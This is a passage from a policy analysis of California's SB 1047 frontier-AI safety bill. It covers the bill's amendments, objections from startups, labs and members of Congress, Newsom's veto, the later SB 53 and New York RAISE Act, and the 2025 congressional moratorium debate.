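A lab that has no product yet has more to gain from moving. SB 1047 imposed duties before training began, and a lab that trained its first model in Texas could reasonably argue that those duties did not apply until it offered the model to Californians. Founders may also choose another state because they believe California is hostile to them. The National Venture Capital Association warned in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that even a slight migration of startups could reduce state revenue, because California relies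 heavily on taxes on capital gains. But those taxes depend largely on where founders and investors live, so the state would lose much less if a startup reincorporated in Texas while its founders stayed in Palo Alto than if they moved too.

### Whether compliance would crush small firms

Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is about the same for large and small companies. If writing a safety protocol, running the tests and hiring an outside auditor cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, but 2.5% for one that takes in $80 million. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument, saying that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay expensive outside ones. In a July 2024 Fortune article, critics warned that the bill could leave AI in the hands of a few rich companies.

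The $2 million is only an illustration. Li, Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz all warned of heavy burdens, but none of them estimated the cost of compliance in dollars. Neither did Wiener, who called the bill "light touch". Andreessen Horowitz cited an article about OpenAI's possible $5 billion loss that year as evidence that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers, but OpenAI was one of the large developers the bill was meant for.

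Wiener's main reply was that startups would not have to comply, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz called this threshold "largely meaningless", saying that even young AI startups routinely had higher training costs, and citing several that had raised well over $100 million from investors. But the bill's test was the computing cost of a single model, and a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one training run. Wiener also overstated his case, because a startup that did spend that much on one model would have had the same duties as Google.

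The firm also predicted that falling computing prices would soon bring many startups under the bill. Under the bill's cost test, lower prices would have had the opposite effect. If computing prices halved, a training run that once cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and a new model trained at that cost would fall outside the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). When it wrote on August 2, the bill set no minimum spending threshold for companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model. Legislators added a $10 million threshold before the final vote.

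Nonprofit developers had a different problem with the threshold. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out in the same Fortune (2024) article that public or philanthropic organizations might also train covered models. A charity that spent $120 million on an open model for scientists would have had to meet every requirement in SB 1047, even if it sold nothing. Under SB 53's revenue test, it would probably face only the lighter requirements.

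### Whether large developers would stop publishing models

Thresholds do not protect a startup from losing the models it depends on. Lofgren and Li both expected such losses because of the "kill switch", the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model its developer could turn off at any time.

The final text limits a full shutdown to training and to models and copies "controlled by a developer", so it does not support this fear for models that people have already downloaded. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, made the same point to Li in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*. A startup running a downloaded model on its own computers could keep using it. A startup that used a model through the developer's servers could lose access in a shutdown, but it already depends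 on the developer being willing to keep serving it.

Liability was a better reason to worry, because SB 1047 would have made publishing a powerful model's weights legally riskier than selling access to it. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The bill would have required developers to describe how they tested for risks from such modifications, and would have barred a release if a modified copy posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

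SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that shifted liability to others in exchange for access to a developer's products, so developers could not have passed their liability on to startups that used their models. This would have protected startups from unfair licenses, but it would also have given developers another reason not to offer open licenses.

Organizations that favored some regulation shared the concern. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported responsible AI development but wanted changes so that the bill would not harm open source. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta launched, warned that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make startups more dependent on proprietary ones.

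Some opponents exaggerated the liability. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models for harm, but the final bill required reasonable care. Wiener argued that the bill added little to existing law. Anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, he said, while only the attorney general could sue for a violation of the bill's safety duties. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually block negligence claims for purely economic losses. That reply is weak for the disasters SB 1047 addressed, because people hurt in an attack on a power station, for example, would have physical injuries, and most would have no contract with the developer.

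Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations, so startups could have kept using every open model then available. They risked falling behind later if American companies kept their largest new models closed. Startups might then have turned to Chinese open models, an outcome that opponents who worried about China had good reason to dislike. Most of those models were still well below the 10^26 threshold in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates.

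Whether the danger justified the burden was a matter of judgment. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report in which a federal telecommunications agency, based on the evidence then available, recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. More capable models could change that recommendation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener thought the bill would encourage developers to reduce risks before release without unduly burdening open-source work.

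The later laws give large developers much less reason to keep their models closed. SB 53 does not make them liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A large developer must follow its own safety framework and summarize its risk assessments whether its model is open or closed. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 was stricter and banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Even so, a developer was responsible for another person's misuse only if its own actions were a substantial cause, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm. The 2026 amendment dropped the ban.

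### Three companies under the four texts

The table below tests the replies about location and thresholds on particular companies. It uses the final text of SB 1047, SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the amendment that the New York State Senate (2026) took up the following January. The second company's training run is assumed to have cost $120 million, and for the New York results, each company is assumed to offer its model there.

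| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | Does moving help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup that fine-tunes an open model for $2 million | No duties | No duties | No duties | No duties | It has nothing to escape |
| Lab with a model above 10^26 operations and $80 million in revenue | Full duties | Light duties, no fine | Full duties | Light duties, no fine | Little, if it keeps selling in the state |
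| Developer with billions in revenue that moves to Texas and sells in both states | Full duties, though those before training are open to dispute | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Very little |

The startup in this argument is far below every threshold. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule began at $10 million in spending. The first RAISE Act had a $5 million threshold for distillation, but its duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a startup that adapts a very large model does not take on the original developer's computing total. Both count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, which could worry such a startup, but they define a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself used or intends to use.

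Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned copy of a model counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the wording meant that a startup's version, fine-tuned for $2 million, was neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, so the original developer might not have been responsible for it. The drafters probably intended the original developer to be responsible. Another clause covered copies combined with other software, so the startup's finished product might still have counted as a derivative.

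The choice between a cost test and a revenue test matters most for the lab. Under SB 1047, its fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have reached $12 million, equal to 15% of its annual revenue. The first RAISE Act capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Neither bill would have applied if the training run had cost $90 million.

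Under SB 53, the lab must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report with each new model. The report covers details like the release date, supported languages and intended uses, much of which companies normally publish anyway. The amended RAISE Act is similar but gives the lab less time to report most incidents. These duties are too light to justify moving an office. The duties would increase in the year after the lab's revenue passed $500 million, or if a company with that much revenue bought it.

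A large developer that moves to Texas keeps its main duties under California and New York law because it still sells in both states. The amended RAISE Act also requires it to file a disclosure statement listing any offices it has in New York. It would escape the act only if it stopped developing, offering and operating its frontier models in New York.

### Evidence from Europe and California

Opponents' best real examples of regulation limiting access to AI came from Europe. Lofgren blamed Europe's precautionary rules for Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) there. Andreessen Horowitz also cited Apple's announcement that it might delay AI features in the European Union. But the article the firm cited attributed Apple's decision to the EU's "big tech law", the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition rather than AI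 safety.

These cases show that large companies will sometimes withhold a product from a rich market because of its laws. But opponents picked two examples and did not count the models that companies released in Europe as usual, so we can't tell from them how often this happens or whether a law like SB 53 would cause it. Neither company needed to move its headquarters, so the European cases support Lofgren's warning that companies might keep models out of California more than her warning that they would incorporate elsewhere.

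The evidence about California's economy in 2024 also did not isolate the effect of regulation. Andreessen Horowitz reported that the state ranked ninth in new technology businesses in 2023 and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs since 2022. Wiener replied to such pessimism by pointing to San Francisco's recovery after people had declared Miami and Austin the new centers of technology. Neither compared companies that California regulated with similar companies that it did not, and hiring also depends on many other things, such as interest rates and housing costs.

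SB 53 offers a better test because it took effect on a known date, January 1, 2026. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) provides a useful baseline: in October 2025, 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California. If that number fell to 30, the law might be responsible, but two fast-growing companies in Paris or Beijing might also have displaced two from California. If it rose, the AI boom might have hidden a loss that the law caused.

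Investment totals are also hard to interpret. A few very large deals can dominate a year's figure, and money raised by a company in San Francisco may pay for data centers in Texas. New office leases are better evidence of where people will work, but companies often plan them years ahead, so leases signed in early 2026 may reflect decisions made before SB 53 became law. Developers may also have stayed because they expected Congress to override the state's rules.

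A fairer comparison would track companies subject to all of SB 53's duties against other California AI companies over time. If the law drives companies away, the first group should move a larger share of its staff and investment out of the state. But Brookings estimated that only about five to eight companies have the full duties, so one company's decision could change the result. Companies' stated reasons for moving would help, but they need to be checked against the law, because a large developer that blamed SB 53 for its move and kept selling to Californians would still have to publish its safety framework.

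## SB 1047: what its sponsor conceded and why it was vetoed

Senator Wiener publicly disputed many of these objections, but he also rewrote SB 1047 to meet them. He amended the bill on June 5, 2024, and the Assembly's privacy committee amended it again at a hearing on June 18. The largest set of amendments came on August 15, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill. The table compares the bill Wiener introduced in February (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024) with the version the Legislature sent to Newsom.

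| Argument it answered | Provision | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups and open source | Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs |
| Startups and open source | Fine-tuning another company's model | No threshold; the main duties fall on the original developer | The company doing the fine-tuning becomes a developer at 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
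| Startups and open source | CalCompute, a public computing cluster | The Department of Technology hires consultants to create it | A consortium plans it and tries to place it in the University of California |
| Legal liability | Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Legal liability | Developers' certifications | Under penalty of perjury | Ordinary signed statements |
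| Legal liability | Civil penalties for developers | For any violation | Only if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat |
| Administrative burden | Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Administrative burden | Prices | Uniform public price lists for models and computing | No requirement |

Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives a reason for each August change. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors, so his list is good evidence of what the sponsors said they were doing, though he presents each change as favorably as possible. The clearest record of a request for changes is a July 23 letter in which Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill if she made a long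 list of amendments.

### Startups and open source

The February bill covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing power, so this test would eventually have covered cheap models from small companies. By the June 18 hearing, the bill had dropped the test and covered only models that exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million. Wiener said he wanted to focus on "the well-resourced developers of the largest and most powerful frontier models", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. It is unclear which critic prompted the change.

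The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the cost floor made it explicit that the bill applied to only a handful of big companies. But it also meant that a cheap model could match an expensive one and escape the bill. Some critics didn't notice the change. The AI Alliance was still objecting to the "similar performance" test in mid-August, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

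Legislators revised the fine-tuning threshold several times. In the June 5 version, a company that fine-tuned someone else's model became responsible for it if it used more than 25% of the original computing power. The privacy committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, but its staff noted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the original developer would be responsible for any changes below that level, and that small changes can matter. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behavior after roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of that amount.

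The staff's solution was to let a state body adjust the threshold from 2027. That body could also lower the threshold, which would worry any startup that adapts large models. Anthropic asked for a floor of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The sponsors accepted the $10 million and left out the percentage. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's formula would have set the floor at $100 million.

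The $10 million floor might have made no difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the compute threshold alone would have excluded anyone spending less than that. The floor mattered because, as Calvin pointed out, no agency could change it, so it protected small companies from decisions by future regulators.

The August amendments did less for companies that publish open models, which still had to consider what other people might turn their models into. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI said in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and appeased a couple of leading companies. That is too harsh, because the sponsors also clarified that a developer would be responsible only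 for harm its model had caused or materially enabled. It would not be responsible if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Legislators had already narrowed the shutdown duty in June.

Moving CalCompute was not really a concession, because it was a benefit for startups and researchers and imposed no duty on anyone. Wiener agreed in June to place it in the state's university system, and Calvin wrote that the move would support open-source and academic researchers who lacked large computers. The final text was weaker than his description, requiring only "reasonable efforts" to put the cluster in the University of California, and the plan depended on money that legislators had not yet provided.

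### Legal liability

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the bill's focus from results to conduct. The February bill required a developer's safety protocol to give reasonable assurance that the model would not have dangerous capabilities, or that safeguards would prevent critical harm. The final version required the developer to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take in its position, so a company that tested carefully and still missed something could have complied.

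Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care is the most common standard in liability law. The change also brought the bill closer to a duty Californians already had. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), cites an existing law that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

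Opponents had made the old "reasonable assurance" standard sound stricter than it was. Researchers at Caltech called the confidence they thought it required "virtually impossible", although the bill then stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that such misreadings probably contributed to the phrase's removal. Three weeks after the removal, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still wrote, in a letter asking Newsom for a veto, that the bill was "demanding unrealistic guarantees".

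The perjury penalty was easier to give up. Y Combinator had warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024). Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify. Anthropic also wanted the word removed as unnecessary. The sponsors agreed and noted that existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would still apply, so they lost little legally by removing the bill's most alarming word.

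The limit on penalties was a bigger concession. Under the February text, the attorney general could seek a fine for a violation even if no one had been harmed. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and considered it one of the bill's main faults. It argued that AI safety was so new that the state might order the wrong precautions. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, then found many ambiguities in it the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic preferred that companies write their own protocols and share liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe. The sponsors limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, and told courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

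This approach is weak against disasters, because a fine cannot undo mass deaths and a company may be unable to pay for the harm it caused. The fines were also small compared with the harm. The maximum fine for a first violation involving a model that used $200 million of computing power was $20 million, or 4% of the $500 million in damage at which certain attacks and crimes counted as critical harms. The attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap in this way.

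Under the amended bill, the attorney general could still seek an injunction, a court order to stop breaking the law, before a catastrophe. Silicon Republic was therefore not quite right to report that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until one occurred. The February text allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk, and the August amendments dropped that condition, though Calvin pointed out that California courts already required a threat of irreparable injury. The sponsors also removed deletion of a model, which Anthropic had called extreme, from the listed remedies, but a court could still order any relief it thought appropriate.

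### Administrative burden

The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' certifications, written safety standards, charged fees and advised on AI emergencies. Anthropic wanted to eliminate the division because it expected it to have very wide discretion in a fast-moving field and no experience building frontier models. Calvin said the division was removed because of worries about "excessive institutional overhead".

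Much of the division's work remained in the bill. The Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute threshold, issued safety guidance and written binding rules for auditors, subject to approval by a nine-member board. Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able only to raise the threshold, but the final bill also let the agency lower it. The February version would have required developers to implement the guidance, while the final version required them only to consider it.

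Almost nobody seems to have defended the uniform price lists. The February bill would have required model developers and cloud companies to publish a single price schedule for all customers. By April, legislators had amended it to let cloud companies give discounts to universities and public bodies. Anthropic then asked for the whole section to be removed because it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Calvin wrote that both startups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences.

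An objection from the California Chamber of Commerce made the bill stricter. Under the spring versions, developers could avoid most duties by determining before training that a model would lack hazardous capabilities. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The privacy committee agreed that the exemption made no sense and removed it, so the full duties would have applied to every developer of a covered model.

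Besides removing duties, legislators traded some for others. The same committee required outside audits starting in 2028. The August amendments moved the start to 2026 but dropped the requirement that developers get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

### Anthropic's requests and OpenAI's objection

Frontier developers responded differently to the amended bill, as two letters of August 21 show. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this and did not formally endorse the bill. Its earlier concern about innovation had been "greatly reduced", and it expected the cost of compliance to be manageable.

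Legislators accepted several of Anthropic's most important requests, including most of its proposed limits on fines and the elimination of the Frontier Model Division. They refused to drop the rule that cloud companies must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model. They also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and whistleblower protections that it considered too broad.

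Anthropic later judged SB 1047 more harshly. In 2024 it had praised the bill for leaving the details of safety protocols to developers, but when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates."

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill and asked for no amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that national security and competitiveness required federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws". He wrote that a federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of countries like China, and that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general and the new board only to argue that federal agencies were better suited to the work.

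In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He also took OpenAI's letter as an admission that developers could implement the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI had not conceded this. It supported the intent of "some" provisions, and a company that doesn't discuss whether a law is workable may not think it is. But Wiener was right that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision he could change.

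If OpenAI's objection was that California was doing the legislating, Wiener could not have satisfied the company by amending SB 1047, because the bill would still have been a state law even with much higher thresholds and much smaller fines.

Some of the reasons behind the objection were easier to address. OpenAI feared that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. The final bill required the state's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so California could have relied partly on those agencies' expertise. OpenAI also feared conflicting rules. The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, but the Constitution already guaranteed that. Wiener could have added a clause ending the bill's requirements once Congress passed its own. SB 53's federal compliance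 pathway later did part of this. In 2024, however, there was no federal safety law for such a clause to refer to.

Other opponents had objections that were just as hard to meet, for reasons unrelated to the venue. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, joined a coalition that acknowledged the amendments were in good faith but said they could not fix the bill's basic fault, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Removing that feature would have meant writing a different bill. Before the August changes, Meta's state policy manager called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

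Anthropic partly agreed with OpenAI, writing that national security issues "might be best handled at the federal level" in theory. But it expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. In practice, then, the companies disagreed mainly about whether Congress would act. OpenAI pointed to three federal bills it had endorsed, which it said would support the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and train workers. None of these measures would require a developer to test a model. In September 2026, two years after the letters, senators were still negotiating a draft of national safety rules, so Anthropic's view of Congress has proved more accurate than OpenAI's.

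### The Democrats in Congress

On August 15, eight of California's House Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Besides Lofgren, the signers were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called it rare for members of Congress to step into state politics this way. The signers wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

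Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Politico suggested a personal motive, since Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Colleagues without that possible motive raised similar objections.

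The eight members sent their letter before the August amendments passed. Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly about the new version. They praised its public reporting rules and supported whistleblower protection and CalCompute, but still opposed the bill. They argued that the science of testing AI models was too undeveloped to support such a law, and repeated Lofgren's warning about open models. They also complained that the bill addressed "speculative misuse" instead of demonstrable harms such as scams.

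Lofgren and Eshoo also used one of Wiener's concessions against him. Supporters repeatedly stressed that only a few large companies would have to comply, but the two representatives saw "real danger" in that because those companies could influence the regulators and protect their own position. They wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to comply safely with the same requirements. Startups had been asking for the opposite, and a single threshold seems unlikely to have satisfied both.

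Their argument for federal rather than state regulation was more careful than OpenAI's. They noted that they had fought in Congress to protect California's privacy and clean air laws from preemption, but argued that AI was different because the federal interest was substantial and only the federal government could negotiate international rules. They added that the American lead over China was not guaranteed and that the country must avoid damaging innovation.

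Supporters objected to hearing this from members of a Congress that had not acted. Gandhi wrote in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply for the youth group Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, that the members were "mired in gridlock on federal AI regulation" while obstructing the state. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the members to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had praised, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

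### Newsom's veto message

Opposition in Sacramento grew despite the concessions. The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). In the state Senate, only one member had voted against the broader version in May, but nine voted against the final one. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill as it awaited Newsom's decision (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

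In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good." He raised innovation concerns only in general terms. He did not predict that companies would leave, and he did not mention startups or open-source developers.

Governor Newsom's main complaint was that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost instead of their actual risk. He thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, in which case the law would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. For example, the bill would not have covered a small model trained only on genetic data, even if it could help someone design a virus, but it would have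 covered a large general model that customers used only to write menus.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said Newsom had accused the bill of both not going far enough and going too far. Those complaints are compatible if size is a poor measure of danger. Wiener could have given a better answer by pointing to his February bill, which would have covered some smaller models through a performance test that he dropped when he added the cost floor. That test used general benchmarks, so it might still have missed the genetic model in the example. Even so, Wiener had made the bill depend more on size and cost partly to reassure small companies, and Newsom then vetoed it for relying on those measures.

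Newsom wanted regulation to consider whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. That makes sense for a system that runs part of a power grid, because the state can regulate the operator. It works less well against deliberate attacks, because attackers have no reason to obey limits on use. Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that nobody can enforce such limits once developers have built an unsafe system.

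Newsom sided with Wiener on who should regulate. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's "potential national security implications", and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He thus expressly rejected the argument that OpenAI had put first, and he did not mention China or an AI race.

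Lofgren praised the veto the same day and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI*, 2024). She and Newsom agreed that regulation needed a better empirical basis. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that his bill lacked one, given the researchers who had helped write it.

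Newsom's veto message was a public justification, so it cannot show which argument mattered most to him in private. He may have preferred to give technical reasons rather than say that the industry had persuaded him. But his stated reasons left room for another bill. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. Wiener said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while the bill could still be amended, and promised to work with the expert group Newsom had convened.

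## The 2025 moratorium: the patchwork argument in Congress

Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047 but left California free to pass another bill, and other states were writing AI laws too. In 2025 opponents of state regulation turned to Congress, which could block every state's laws at once. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Its supporters had repeatedly warned about China, and many of its opponents agreed that the race with China mattered.

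### How the three arguments fit together

Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud computing company CoreWeave, made the full patchwork argument in written testimony for a Senate hearing in May 2025. He wrote that states would define the same terms differently, so companies might have to design different products for different states. This would raise costs, hurt newer firms like his the most, and create "a competitive disadvantage for American companies in the global AI race" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, hearing transcript, 2025). His testimony combines the innovation framing, which stresses harm to newer firms, with the race framing, which warns about foreign rivals.

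Trade groups made the same case more briefly. Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, told The Texas Tribune that the country was in a race with China and that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" (*Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for "a national policy, rather than a patchwork of state regulations" (*U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation*).

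The patchwork argument makes up for a weakness in the race framing. A single duty to publish safety documents probably delays a model's release by days, which is too little to matter against an American lead of about seven months, but fifty such duties might matter. The total delay would be 150 days, or about five months, which is most of the lead, if each state's law delayed every release by three days, a company had to deal with the states one after another, and no work done for one state helped with the next.

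That example depends on many states regulating the same thing in ways that a company cannot satisfy all at once. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said at the hearing that most American companies of any size follow European privacy law throughout the United States because "it is just more efficient." A company can often avoid conflicts between state laws in the same way, by following one state's rule everywhere. For example, a company that reports safety incidents within New York's usual 72 hours also meets California's usual deadline.

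Supporters of preemption answered this with a different complaint. In a June summary of his proposal, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote that no single state should have "the power to set AI rules for the entire country", as quoted in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025). Vice President JD Vance told a podcast host that he did not want "California's progressive regulations" to control AI. If every company follows California's rules nationwide, Californians have much power over people who cannot vote there. That is a reasonable objection, but it isn't about a patchwork, since those companies would have one set of rules to follow rather than fifty.

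### How many state bills concerned frontier models

MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) counted 1,064 AI-related bills across all 50 states in the 2025 session. Far fewer become law. The Markup cited Stanford researchers who found that 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, a total equal to about one-eighth of the number of bills counted in 2025 alone.

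Neither figure shows how many of the measures concerned frontier models. No state had a frontier safety law when the Senate voted on July 1, 2025. The governors signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act later that year, and together the two made up about one in 500 of the bills that MultiState was tracking.

Most of the laws at stake dealt with subjects other than frontier AI safety. In June, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published the committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*, which listed laws on sexual deepfakes, AI-generated political ads, automated decisions about individuals and state agencies' own use of AI. A ban on deepfakes in one state does not conflict with a frontier safety law in another, because a company can comply with both.

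The patchwork argument is stronger for companies that sell AI products in many regulated fields. A firm that makes hiring software, for example, could face a different definition of a biased algorithm in every state. The argument is also stronger as a forecast than as a description of the law in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that several pending state bills could pass, and companies plan data centers years ahead. But the prospect of many future laws did not require Congress to suspend existing ones, and the forecast included no estimate of how much delay frontier safety laws would cause.

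### The May hearing

OpenAI and Google had complained to the White House about state AI rules in March 2025, and Google had asked outright for preemption. Cruz took up the cause at a May 8 hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, which he chaired. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, he said that the way to beat China was to innovate, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In his opening statement he praised Congress for regulating the early internet lightly, including through a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes. That moratorium barred certain state taxes but did not stop states from protecting people online.

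Cruz told the witnesses that SB 1047 would have created "a California DMV for AI model registration" and said it was "overwhelmingly defeated", although both houses of the legislature had passed it by wide margins before Newsom vetoed it. He asked how harmful it would be for the United States to require government approval before a model's release. Altman said it would be "disastrous", and Smith warned against such requirements "at state levels". But SB 1047 would not have required the state to approve models. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, replied that he did not think anyone on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval. Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough for now, and Altman said no.

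Altman gave the hearing's best-known answer later, to Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming. She said the American lead over China had shrunk to about six months and asked him what a patchwork of rules would do to competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad" and that he found it hard to imagine "how to comply with 50 different sets of regulation." Lummis asked whether any of the other witnesses disagreed, and none spoke up. The Associated Press article *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) says Altman made these remarks to Cruz, but the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript shows that he was answering Lummis.

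Altman also told Lummis that he instead wanted "One Federal framework that is light touch". Cruz ended the hearing by asking all four witnesses whether they would support "a 10-year learning period" for the states or some other form of preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of one federal approach. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, wanted an aligned federal approach with thoughtful regulation, and Intrator agreed. Smith wanted to let the federal government lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". All four witnesses endorsed national rules, but none clearly supported a ten-year period without any.

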